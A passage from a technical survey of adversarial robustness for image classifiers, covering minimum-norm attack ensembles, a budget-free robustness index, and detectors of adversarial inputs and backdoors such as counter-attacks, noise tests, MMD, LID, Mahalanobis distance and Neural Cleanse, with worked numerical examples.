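Each run of AutoAttack gives only one point on the curve. Scionis and colleagues get the whole curve from a pool of minimum-norm attacks. Running every attack in full would take too long, so they decide in advance how to divide a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes) among the attacks.

The pool contains seven attacks, not all of which work in every norm. Six are existing methods, including FMN, DDN, ALMA and σ-zero. The seventh, APGD$_{\min}$, is a new version of APGD that adjusts the allowed perturbation length during the search, as FMN does, so it doesn't need a separate run for each budget. Each attack can use up to 1,000 queries per run. Most can also start from five random points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong labels.

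To choose among these options, the team uses a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. List every affordable way to give one run more queries, in steps of 100.
3. For each, divide the rise in AttackBench's optimality score, averaged over a set of models, by the number of added queries.
4. Make the change with the highest result, and repeat until the queries run out or nothing improves the score.

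Suppose one attack reaches a score of 90% with 200 queries, and another reaches 95% with 1,000. They gain 0.45 and 0.095 percentage points per query, so the algorithm picks the first attack. If adding the second would raise the combined score to 98%, it would gain only 0.008 points per query, and a different attack may be a better use of the queries. A strong attack can thus be left out because it finds much the same perturbations as the others. DDN came first in AttackBench's $\ell_2$ ranking for CIFAR-10, but none of the $\ell_2$ ensembles includes it.

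The team tested 30 models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They used 17 of the models to build ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries and held back the other 13. The average optimality scores of the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the ensembles had not overfitted to the 17 models.

To compare whole curves, the team ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines. They also compared robust accuracy at one standard budget for each norm. The table gives the results for the 13 held-back models with 12,000 queries, where a lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

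| Norm | Models where the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Models where it did so at the standard budget | Ensemble's average robust accuracy at the standard budget, relative to AutoAttack's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| $\ell_2$ | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles' advantage is clearest in $\ell_2$, where they needed only 4,000 queries to match or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget on all 13 models. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 20.3%, while the largest ensemble reduced it to 15.5%. In $\ell_\infty$, the norm of the best-known leaderboard, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the standard budget and needed at most 6,691 queries. The whole-curve differences in that norm are mostly a few tenths of a point, so drawing straight lines between AutoAttack's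 ten points could affect some of them.

The smaller ensembles can save time in testing whether a new defence improves on an old one. More queries can only lower the new defence's curve. If 4,000 queries already put that curve below the old defence's 12,000-query curve, Scionis and colleagues recommend rejecting the new defence without further tests. However, the old defence's curve is also an overestimate, and a better attack might lower it below the new one's.

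Every attack in the pool relies on gradients, so it has no counterpart to Square. The team acknowledge that the pool cannot faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients. The query limit does not include the computation needed to run the whole pool on the 17 models when building the ensembles.

### Rankings over all budgets

The choice of budget affected the rankings considerably. In $\ell_2$, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places, and in $\ell_\infty$, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. Some of these moves reflect small differences in robust accuracy. At the standard $\ell_2$ budget, five of the CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a change of less than two points could move a model four places.

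Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to avoid choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. These distances describe an imaginary model, called the defence frontier, that is as robust on every image as the best real model. The index is

$$\text{DOI} = \frac{\text{area under the model's curve}}{\text{area under the defence frontier's curve}}.$$

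Suppose the distances for models A and B list the images in the same order. The frontier's distances are then 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of 0.78. A's index is 0.60/0.78, or 77%, and B's is 0.66/0.78, or 85%.

The index depends on which models and attacks are in the pools. Adding a third model with a distance of 2.0 on the first image and 0.1 on the others would raise the frontier's mean to 1.10. A's index would fall to 55% and B's to 60%, although neither model had changed. Their order would stay the same, because every model's area is divided by the same number. A stronger attack, however, can change the order, because it can shorten one model's distances more than another's.

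The area under the whole curve equals the mean distance, so ranking by this index is the same as ranking by mean distance. There is no need to choose a budget, because the index gives every budget equal weight, up to the largest distance in the pool. B's lead over A, for example, comes entirely from budgets above 0.6, so A is the better choice if attackers can only make changes smaller than that.

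Real models show the same conflict. Under AutoAttack in $\ell_2$ at the standard budget, a CIFAR-10 model trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations had a robust accuracy of 71.1%, while one trained against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations together had 58.9%. But the second model did better at larger budgets, and its index was slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.5%.

A model also has a separate index for each norm. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest index in $\ell_\infty$, 87.7%, ranked 13th of 20 in $\ell_0$, 14th in $\ell_1$ and 16th in $\ell_2$. A model trained against $\ell_1$ perturbations ranked in the top three in $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ but 16th in $\ell_\infty$. On ImageNet, the same five models made up the top half in $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$.

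### What distances in a norm leave out

No way of summarising the distances can correct for a norm that poorly reflects how much a change matters to a person. For example, a 7 might be drawn in white lines one pixel thick, with a top bar of 10 pixels and a slanted stem of 15 pixels below it. Moving the whole digit one pixel to the right turns 16 pixels black and 16 white. This change has an $\ell_2$ length of √32, or about 5.7, though a person would hardly notice it. Erasing the bar changes only 10 pixels and has a length of about 3.2, but what remains looks like a 1.

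The smaller change alters the true class, so "1" is now the correct output. Robust accuracy at a budget of 4 counts "1" as an error and "7" as correct. The same budget excludes the one-pixel shift, even though a classifier should withstand it. The other norms don't fix this, since the shift is also larger in $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, and both changes have an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1.

Large budgets can make robust classification impossible. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, cannot exceed 10%. The standard budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, is far smaller. But a figure that averages over all budgets may include some so large that the original label no longer makes sense.

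Distances from different datasets are not directly comparable either. Some software multiplies pixel values by 255, which multiplies every $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distance by 255. Image size also affects $\ell_2$ distances. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so changing every value by the same amount gives an $\ell_2$ distance seven times as large.

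The standard budgets correct for this unevenly. Scionis and colleagues use $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet, which allow roughly the same change per value. Their $\ell_1$ budgets of 12 and 40 allow about one-fifteenth as much change per value on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, and their $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 allow half as much.

Robustness figures also depend on the classes, even when the budget and image size are the same. At 8/255, the leading CIFAR-100 model keeps 57% of its clean accuracy, compared with 79% for the leading CIFAR-10 model. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and far fewer training images for each, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a worse defence.

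## Can computed perturbations reveal adversarial or poisoned samples?

Researchers have used the distance to the decision boundary to judge inputs as well as classifiers. An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the input just across the boundary. A second attack should then need a much smaller perturbation, or fewer steps, to move it back than to change the label of an ordinary image.

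In the earlier linear example, the point (4, 2) was 2 away from the boundary. DeepFool multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02, so it would move the point by 2.04. A second attack would then need to move the point only 0.04 to return it to the boundary, one-fiftieth of the original distance.

### Attacking the input a second time

Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, use the Carlini–Wagner attack to detect images that the same attack has already perturbed. They run the attack on every incoming image and flag the image if the resulting perturbation is shorter than a threshold. They credit the general idea to Worzyk and Kramer, who tried it on MNIST in 2018.

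They also proved that the method works under certain conditions. Suppose the first attack succeeds, approaches a point $x^*$ on the boundary, and stops within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. For a ReLU network and the $\ell_2$ norm, a second attack with suitable settings stays within $3\varepsilon$ of $x^*$, so its perturbation is at most $4\varepsilon$ long. As the first attack runs longer, $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero while the distances of clean images stay the same, so the detector's AUROC approaches 1.

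The proof makes assumptions that nobody can check on a large network, so Rottmann and colleagues also tested the detector on real images. They ran both attacks for 1,000 steps. In $\ell_2$ the AUROC was 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on ImageNet. The detector still worked when the two attacks used different norms, although on CIFAR-10 the AUROC fell to 89.2% for an $\ell_0$ attack followed by an $\ell_\infty$ one. With thresholds chosen to favour catching attacks over sparing clean images, the CIFAR-10 results were:

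| Norm of both attacks | Threshold | Adversarial inputs flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 5.01 | 94.5% | 15.2% |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.0089 | 96.3% | 4.2% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.032 | 98.4% | 16.3% |

The second attack usually restored the original label as well, including for 4,997 of 5,000 adversarial inputs in $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10. The share dropped to 73% when the first attack targeted a particular wrong label, probably because the nearest boundary then often belongs to a third class.

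The method's weakness is that the attacker decides where to stop. The proof and experiments cover an attacker who minimises the perturbation as far as possible and does not try to make the network more confident in the wrong label than misclassification requires. Rottmann and colleagues left the effect of extra confidence to future work and do not claim that the detector is impossible to evade.

### Counting the steps

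Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, measure how many steps the second attack takes instead of how far it moves the image. They first used CLEVER to estimate distances to the boundary for 100 clean images from each of two datasets and for adversarial versions of them. CLEVER took about 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, which is far too slow for screening inputs. Counting attack steps gave similar information much faster.

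The main detector uses the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small fast gradient sign steps within a budget. The table compares this detector's AUROC with the CLEVER distances on the same networks. JSMA is an attack that changes a few pixels at a time.

| Inputs | MNIST: distance | MNIST: AUROC | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.56 | – | 0.385 | – |
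| Fast gradient sign | 0.109 | 0.992 | 0.274 | 0.712 |
| BIM | 0.026 | 1.000 | 0.033 | 0.864 |
| JSMA | 0.055 | 0.992 | 0.013 | 0.955 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0004 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.998 |

On CIFAR-10, clean images were 770 times as far from the boundary as Carlini–Wagner inputs, but only 1.4 times as far as fast gradient sign inputs, which the detector often missed. Zhao and colleagues attribute this weak result to the network, which was only 80.3% accurate. On a CIFAR-10 network with 90.5% accuracy, the AUROC rose to 0.90 for fast gradient sign inputs but fell to 0.92 for Carlini–Wagner inputs. In that test, the Carlini–Wagner attack used a weight of 0.6 on the error term instead of 0.02, which may have pushed the images further past the boundary than necessary.

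The defender needs only clean images to set a threshold. The detector counts the steps for 1,000 of them and converts the count for a new input into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the clean average. If the clean counts do not follow a bell curve, the detector first transforms them so that they roughly do. For example, if clean images took 100 steps on average with a standard deviation of 40, an input that took 20 steps would have a z-score of −2. A threshold of −1.28 flags about 10% of clean images.

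Zhao and colleagues also compared their detector with an older one by matching the older detector's false-alarm rate. On the better CIFAR-10 network, the BIM attack needed an average of 14 steps for adversarial inputs and 65 for clean ones. With a threshold of 35 steps, the detector flagged 93% of adversarial inputs and up to 26% of clean ones. On MNIST, the averages were 16 and 148 steps, and with a threshold of 122 it flagged 99.8% of adversarial inputs and up to 10.3% of clean ones. On ImageNet, the averages were 1 and 4 steps, and with a threshold of 2 it flagged 95.2% of adversarial inputs and 10.4% of clean ones.

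If 1% of inputs were adversarial, only about 3.5% of the inputs flagged on CIFAR-10 would be adversarial. For the $\ell_2$ detector of Rottmann and colleagues, about 19% of flagged inputs would be.

Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who pushes inputs further past the boundary by raising $\kappa$, the extra confidence in the Carlini–Wagner attack. On MNIST, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 8 increased the number of steps the second attack needed from 1 to 43, but also increased the first perturbation's average $\ell_2$ length from 1.71 to 2.53. Even at $\kappa = 20$, the detector missed only about 3% of the inputs, and a second detector, which looks for large distortions, caught those. On CIFAR-10, they tested the detector only with an adversarially trained network. The detector and adversarial training together kept the attack's success rate at or below 3% for perturbations of length up to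 1.6.

This attack was a fairly weak test, because raising confidence increases the number of steps only indirectly. Zhao and colleagues considered an attack aimed directly at a high step count, but dismissed it as infeasible because the step count has no gradient. An attacker might get around this by using a smooth approximation of the step count, as attackers have done against other defences, so the low success rates may not hold against such an attack.

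### Adversarial inputs that lie further from the boundary

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) report results that seem to contradict the idea behind both detectors. They used DeepFool to measure the distance to the nearest boundary, adding a binary search so that it ended exactly on the boundary. The mean $\ell_2$ distance was 0.37 for adversarial inputs and 0.27 for the natural images they were made from. A detector that flagged inputs close to the boundary would probably have done worse than guessing.

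The choice of attack probably explains this. Roth and colleagues do not name the attack for this measurement, but their default was PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, run for 20 steps on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. This form of PGD keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, even after the label changes, which can move the image well into the wrong class.

Another of their measurements supports this. They moved in a straight line from each natural image to its adversarial version and found that the wrong label overtook the right one 43% of the way along, on average. If the attack had stopped just past the boundary, as DeepFool does, the crossing would have been close to 100%. If the boundary were flat, a crossing at 43% would put the adversarial input 57/43, or 1.33, times as far from the boundary as the natural image. The measured ratio is 0.37/0.27, or 1.37.

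The experiment with $\kappa$ is more direct evidence because it changed only how far past the boundary one attack went. The number of steps needed to return rose from 1 to 43. The CIFAR-10 distances also fit, except for BIM. BIM has a fixed budget, like PGD, but its inputs were 12 times closer to the boundary than clean images. Zhao and colleagues used a version called "bim-a". Roth and colleagues describe the other version, "bim-b", as running for a fixed number of steps, so bim-a presumably stops when the label changes. If so, the important difference is whether an attack stops at the boundary, and a fixed budget matters only because attacks with one often continue past it.

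The MNIST distances show that this explanation is incomplete. The fast gradient sign method changed every pixel by up to 0.3 in a single step, without any mechanism for stopping at the boundary. By CLEVER's estimate, the resulting images were still more than 30 times closer to the boundary than clean digits were. Clean digits are so far from the boundary that even a large step may carry them only slightly past it.

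### Testing an input with random noise

Since distance did not separate their inputs, Roth and colleagues measured how the scores change when they add random noise. They found that an adversarial input is much closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset. For PGD with a budget of 8/255, the distance to the original is about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image. Noise therefore tends to shift the input's scores back towards the original class. The shift is usually too small to restore the label, but averaging over many noisy copies makes it measurable.

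Let $y$ be the predicted label, $z$ another class and $\eta$ the noise. The test computes the average change in the lead of $z$ over $y$,

$$g_z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\left(f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\right) - \left(f_z(x) - f_y(x)\right)\right],$$

and converts it into a z-score using the mean and standard deviation of this change for clean images of class $y$. It flags the input if the z-score for any class exceeds a threshold for that pair of classes.

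Suppose an attacker alters a 7 so that the network labels it "1", and adding noise raises the score of "7" relative to "1" by 2.0 on average. For genuine 1s, the average change is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The altered image's z-score is (2.0 − 0.4)/0.5 = 3.2, which is unusually high, so the test can flag the input. The high z-score also suggests that the original label was "7", so the test can correct the label too.

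Against ordinary PGD, the test flagged 99.1% of adversarial inputs and 0.2% of clean ones on a wide CIFAR-10 network, and at least 99.6% of adversarial inputs and at most 1.9% of clean ones on five ImageNet networks. After correction, the wide network classified 92.7% of the CIFAR-10 adversarial inputs correctly, compared with 96.0% of the clean images.

Roth and colleagues then attacked their own test. They computed each PGD step from the average loss over 100 noisy copies, so that the image would keep its wrong label when noise was added. The detection rate on the wide network fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% of clean images flagged, and accuracy on the adversarial inputs fell to 56.0%. They based this approach on an attack that Carlini and Wagner devised for a different detector. They also tried computing gradients through their own test, but this worked less well.

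Other researchers soon found better attacks. *Are Odds Really Odd?: Bypassing Statistical Detection of Adversarial Examples* appeared in July 2019, the same year as the original paper. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes another white-box attack, which used PGD with an objective written for this test and exposed the test's flaws. According to the attackers, the test rests on the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial inputs will work for all of them. The 71.4% is therefore best read as the detection rate against one particular attack.

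### Estimating the distance from a single gradient

Running a full attack on every input is expensive. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, use one gradient computation to estimate how close an input is to an error. If $\ell(x)$ is the loss at the input and $\ell_0$ the lowest loss at which the network makes a mistake, the distance to an error is roughly

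$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell(x)}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|}.$$

As in DeepFool's formula, a larger gradient gives a shorter distance. Finlay and colleagues expected gradient attacks to push images into regions where the gradient is large, so they treated a large gradient as a sign of an attack. A defender cannot compute the loss without the true label, so the detector uses the gradient of the network's outputs instead.

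On CIFAR-10, a target false positive rate of 5% gave a threshold of 2.45. The detector flagged 6% of clean images, 96% of PGD inputs and 100% of Carlini–Wagner inputs. It also flagged every input from the Boundary attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels.

Finlay and colleagues then added a penalty on the size of the gradient to the Carlini–Wagner attack, so that it searched for inputs that would be misclassified without triggering the detector. This version escaped the detector 78% of the time. Its perturbations had a median $\ell_2$ length of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.31 for PGD.

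The detector therefore made the attacker use a perturbation about 2.4 times as long, and its length of 0.81 is above the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. But the network had probably already been trained to be more robust, because the median distance for the undefended network was only 0.09. On an ordinary network, evading the detector might take a much smaller perturbation.

### One pattern for a whole class

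The detectors described so far look for adversarial inputs to a trained network. Neural Cleanse instead uses computed perturbations to look for a backdoor in the network. A backdoor trigger is a small change that makes the network classify almost any image as the attacker's target class, so the defender can look for a class that is unusually easy to reach by applying the same change to every image.

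For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which specifies how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. An image $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p.$$

The search adjusts $p$ and $m$ so that the network assigns the altered images to the chosen class and the mask stays small. It balances these two goals with a weighted sum, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which still uses Neural Cleanse for comparison, runs the search for up to 300 steps per class and stops early if average confidence in the class reaches 99%.

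The next step is to decide whether any mask is unusually small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the rule. Take the median of the sizes, then the median of the absolute deviations from it (the MAD). With $s$ as the size for the suspect class, the score is

$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the mask sizes are normally distributed. A class is suspect if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

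Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 105 and 20. The median is 99.5. The sorted absolute deviations are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 79.5, so the MAD is 2.5. The class with size 20 has a score of 79.5/(1.4826 × 2.5), or about 21, far above the threshold. An ordinary z-score would be only about 3, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

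Some descriptions of the method, including *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), treat a score above 2 as showing a backdoor with 95% confidence. This overstates the confidence, because if the sizes for clean classes follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them fall more than two standard deviations below the centre. A clean network with ten classes would then have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with a thousand classes would almost certainly have one.

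The rule can also miss backdoors. It assumes that most classes are clean, so it fails if many have a backdoor. If five of the ten mask sizes were 20 and the others were 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the median would be 59 and the MAD 39. The small masks would score 0.67. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports highest scores of 0.81 and 1.65 for two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and 1.32 for a clean one, all below the threshold.

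The search for the pattern also has problems. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that it can get stuck in a local minimum and miss even the simple patch triggers Neural Cleanse was designed to find. It can also find a pattern that works almost perfectly for a class without a backdoor. One CIFAR-10 pattern resembled a real aeroplane, so it is unsurprising that the network predicted "aeroplane". To tell such patterns from triggers, *Pick your Poison* compares each pattern's effect before and after an attempt to repair the network. *Quantization Backdoors* adds that the results are unstable and that the settings need tuning to the dataset, the network and even the trigger's shape and size, which a defender does not know.

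### From a suspect class to suspect samples

Neural Cleanse gives the defender a class and a pattern, but not a list of poisoned samples. The defender usually then repairs the network. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes adding the recovered pattern to held-out images, keeping their correct labels, and training the network on them so that it learns to ignore the trigger. The poisoned samples remain in the training set, where they could create the same backdoor in another network trained on it.

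Knowing the target class narrows the search, because in the usual kind of backdoor the poisoned samples carry the target label. Guo and colleagues define the class poisoning ratio as the share of poisoned samples within one class. Suppose a training set of 60,000 digits contains 600 poisoned samples, all labelled "1", and the clean images are divided evenly among the ten digits. The class "1" then has 5,940 clean images and 600 poisoned ones, so the defender has to check 6,540 images rather than 60,000. The class poisoning ratio is about 9%, compared with 1% in the whole training set.

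The defender could then look for the recovered pattern in those images, but this works only if the pattern resembles the real trigger. In *Quantization Backdoors*, it did in only one of the cases tested. A pattern can cause images to be classified as the target class without looking like the trigger, so the defender may identify the right class and still miss every poisoned sample in it.

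## Which other traces separate adversarial inputs from clean ones?

Detectors that attack an input a second time rely on its distance from the decision boundary. Others rely on traces such as unusual pixels, unusual values inside the network, or a prediction that changes too easily. Researchers proposed most of these methods in 2017 and 2018. Many worked well in their original tests, but most of those tests used attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector.

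### Testing a whole batch

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, compared a batch of suspect inputs with a batch of clean ones. Their statistic was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel, a function $k(a,b)$ that measures how similar two inputs are. For batches $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean}\,k(a,a') + \text{mean}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\text{mean}\,k(a,b).$$

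If the average similarity is 0.6 within the first batch, 0.5 within the second and 0.4 between them, the result is 0.3. If both batches come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

To judge whether a value is unusually large, the test mixes the two batches and splits them at random 10,000 times, computing the MMD for each split. It flags the suspect batch if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original. About 5% of clean batches therefore trigger a false alarm.

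On MNIST, 50 fast gradient sign images were enough for the test to succeed in all 200 trials. JSMA, which changes only a few pixels, required 100 images. The test failed to detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per image, even with 500 images. The test also became less reliable when the attacker mixed adversarial inputs with clean ones.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test can flag a batch that contains no adversarial samples, because it responds to any difference from the clean data. Unmodified test digits had an MMD of 0.105 from the training digits, and digits perturbed with a weak fast gradient sign attack had 0.281. Digits that had only been mirrored had 0.306, which is higher than the attacked digits.

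Carlini and Wagner later tried the test on images from their own $\ell_2$ attack and found no significant difference with 100 MNIST images, or even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, blamed such failures on how earlier researchers had used the test. They replaced the simple kernel with one based on a neural network, tuned it to make differences easier to detect, and accounted for possible dependence between adversarial inputs. With these changes, the test could tell natural from adversarial data. Work on statistical detectors continues, for example in *USAD* (2026).

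### Learning from known attacks

A batch test can't be used to identify individual adversarial inputs, so Grosse and colleagues also built a detector by adding an eleventh class for adversarial digits. They trained an ordinary network, attacked it, and trained a second network on a mixture of two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial images. The second network assigned over 99% of fast gradient sign images, 84% of JSMA images and about 0.5% of clean digits to the extra class. Its accuracy on clean digits was 98.0% to 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the original network.

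How well a network handled an unfamiliar attack depended on the attack used to train it. A network trained on JSMA images detected 97% of fast gradient sign images of the usual strength, but one trained on fast gradient sign images detected only 10% of JSMA images and misclassified the rest.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) left the classifier unchanged, attached a small second network to one of its inner layers, and trained that network to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, this detector's accuracy was above 90% for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 10%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the detector's accuracy was at least 85%, except on one weak version of an $\ell_2$ attack, where it did no better than guessing. The test sets had equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

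Metzen and colleagues also attacked their own detector, which many designers at the time did not do. Their attack followed a weighted combination of two gradients, one that increased the classifier's error and one that made the detector more likely to accept the image. With suitable weights, the detector's accuracy fell almost to 50%, while the classifier got fewer than 30% of the images right. Training the detector against this attack raised its accuracy to more than 70%. That is still low for practical use, because a detector with 70% accuracy would flag 30% of clean images if its errors were evenly divided between clean and adversarial images.

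A detector can also learn from the classifier's output alone. Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021), in *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, trained a support vector machine, a standard two-way classifier, on the ten class scores. They compared it with an older method that used only the gap between the two highest scores. On one CIFAR-10 network, both methods were about 94% accurate against the Carlini–Wagner attack. With a mixture of Carlini–Wagner and BIM inputs, the older method fell to 70% and the new one to 88%. The older method probably fell further because Carlini–Wagner inputs have an unusually small gap and BIM inputs an unusually large one, so no single threshold separates both from clean inputs.

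### Density and uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the idea that natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible images and that adversarial perturbations push an image out of it. They measured this in the feature space of the network's last hidden layer. If $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, and $X_t$ contains the training images of the predicted class $t$, the density at $x$ is

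$$\hat{K}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and the class has two training images. An input at distances 1 and 2 from them has a density of 0.19. An input at distances 2 and 3 has a density of only 0.009, so the detector would be much more likely to flag it.

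Feinman and colleagues' second measure uses dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training. They kept dropout on after training and ran each image through the network 50 times. The uncertainty is the variance of the outputs, which is the average squared length of the output vectors minus the squared length of their average. It is zero if every run gives the same probabilities, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if half the runs give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1).

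The two measures detect different attacks. Feinman and colleagues tested two versions of BIM on CIFAR-10. BIM-A, the version that Zhao and colleagues used, stops when the label changes, while BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps. The table shows how often the adversarial image differed from its original in the expected direction.

| Attack | Higher uncertainty | Lower density |
|---|---|---|
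| BIM-A | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| BIM-B | 4.0% | 98.8% |

An attack that continues past the decision boundary can make the network predict the wrong label more consistently than it predicted the right one. The adversarial input then has lower uncertainty than the clean one, but density still separates the two.

Combining the measures gave an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The clean images in each test included some with random noise about as large as the perturbations, so the detector was not simply recognising noise. The separate measures are independent of the attack, but Feinman and colleagues trained the combined detector on examples of all the attacks, so their description of the method as attack-independent does not apply to it.

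### The number of dimensions around an input

The data around two inputs can be equally dense but differ in shape. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures this difference with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet ($2^2$), so the dimension is 2, and eight times as many in a solid block ($2^3$), so the dimension is 3.

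The estimate for an input $x$ uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

$$\text{LID}(x) \approx \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}.$$

A point whose four nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.7, while distances of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 5.8. Natural images vary in relatively few ways, so they should lie on something like a sheet within the much larger space of all images. A perturbation can move an image off the sheet in any direction, and Ma and colleagues expect its neighbours to come from several sheets, which would raise its LID. In one of their illustrations, a normal and an adversarial point had the same density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

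Their detector computes the LID at several layers of the network and learns from normal, noisy and adversarial images how to combine the results. Batches of 100 images and 20 neighbours were enough to tell the groups apart. Soon afterwards, *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found that LID was ineffective when the attacker had computed the adversarial inputs on a different network. The paper also reported problems when the attacker varied how confident the network was in the wrong label.

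### Distance to the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise each class by its average feature vector $\mu_c$. They also compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how much the features vary around these averages and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to the nearest class is

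$$D^2(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a given change count for more in a direction where the features normally vary little. Suppose there are two features. The class "1" has its mean at (0, 0) and the class "7" at (10, 0). In both classes, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5, and they vary independently, so

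$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Inputs at (3, 0) and (0, 2) are both closest to class "1". The squared Mahalanobis distance is $3^2/4 = 2.25$ for the first and $2^2/0.25 = 16$ for the second. The second input is closer to the mean in ordinary distance (2 instead of 3), but it is four standard deviations away instead of 1.5, so it is more suspicious.

If the features in each class follow a bell curve, with the same covariance for every class, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax output. Lee and colleagues therefore expected an ordinary network's features to follow this pattern. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, in Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as using the network's own prediction, which supports their expectation.

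The full detector computes the distance at every layer and combines the results with weights learned from clean and adversarial images. Early layers often separated DeepFool inputs from clean ones better than the last layer did. While flagging 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the detector caught 95.8% of Carlini–Wagner inputs on a ResNet, a common type of deep network, compared with 82.9% for LID. A detector tuned only on fast gradient sign inputs could also detect BIM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner inputs.

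*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that the Mahalanobis distance works about as well without class information. It therefore seems to work by detecting features that are unusual for any image, not just for the predicted class.

### Comparing predictions on a simplified image

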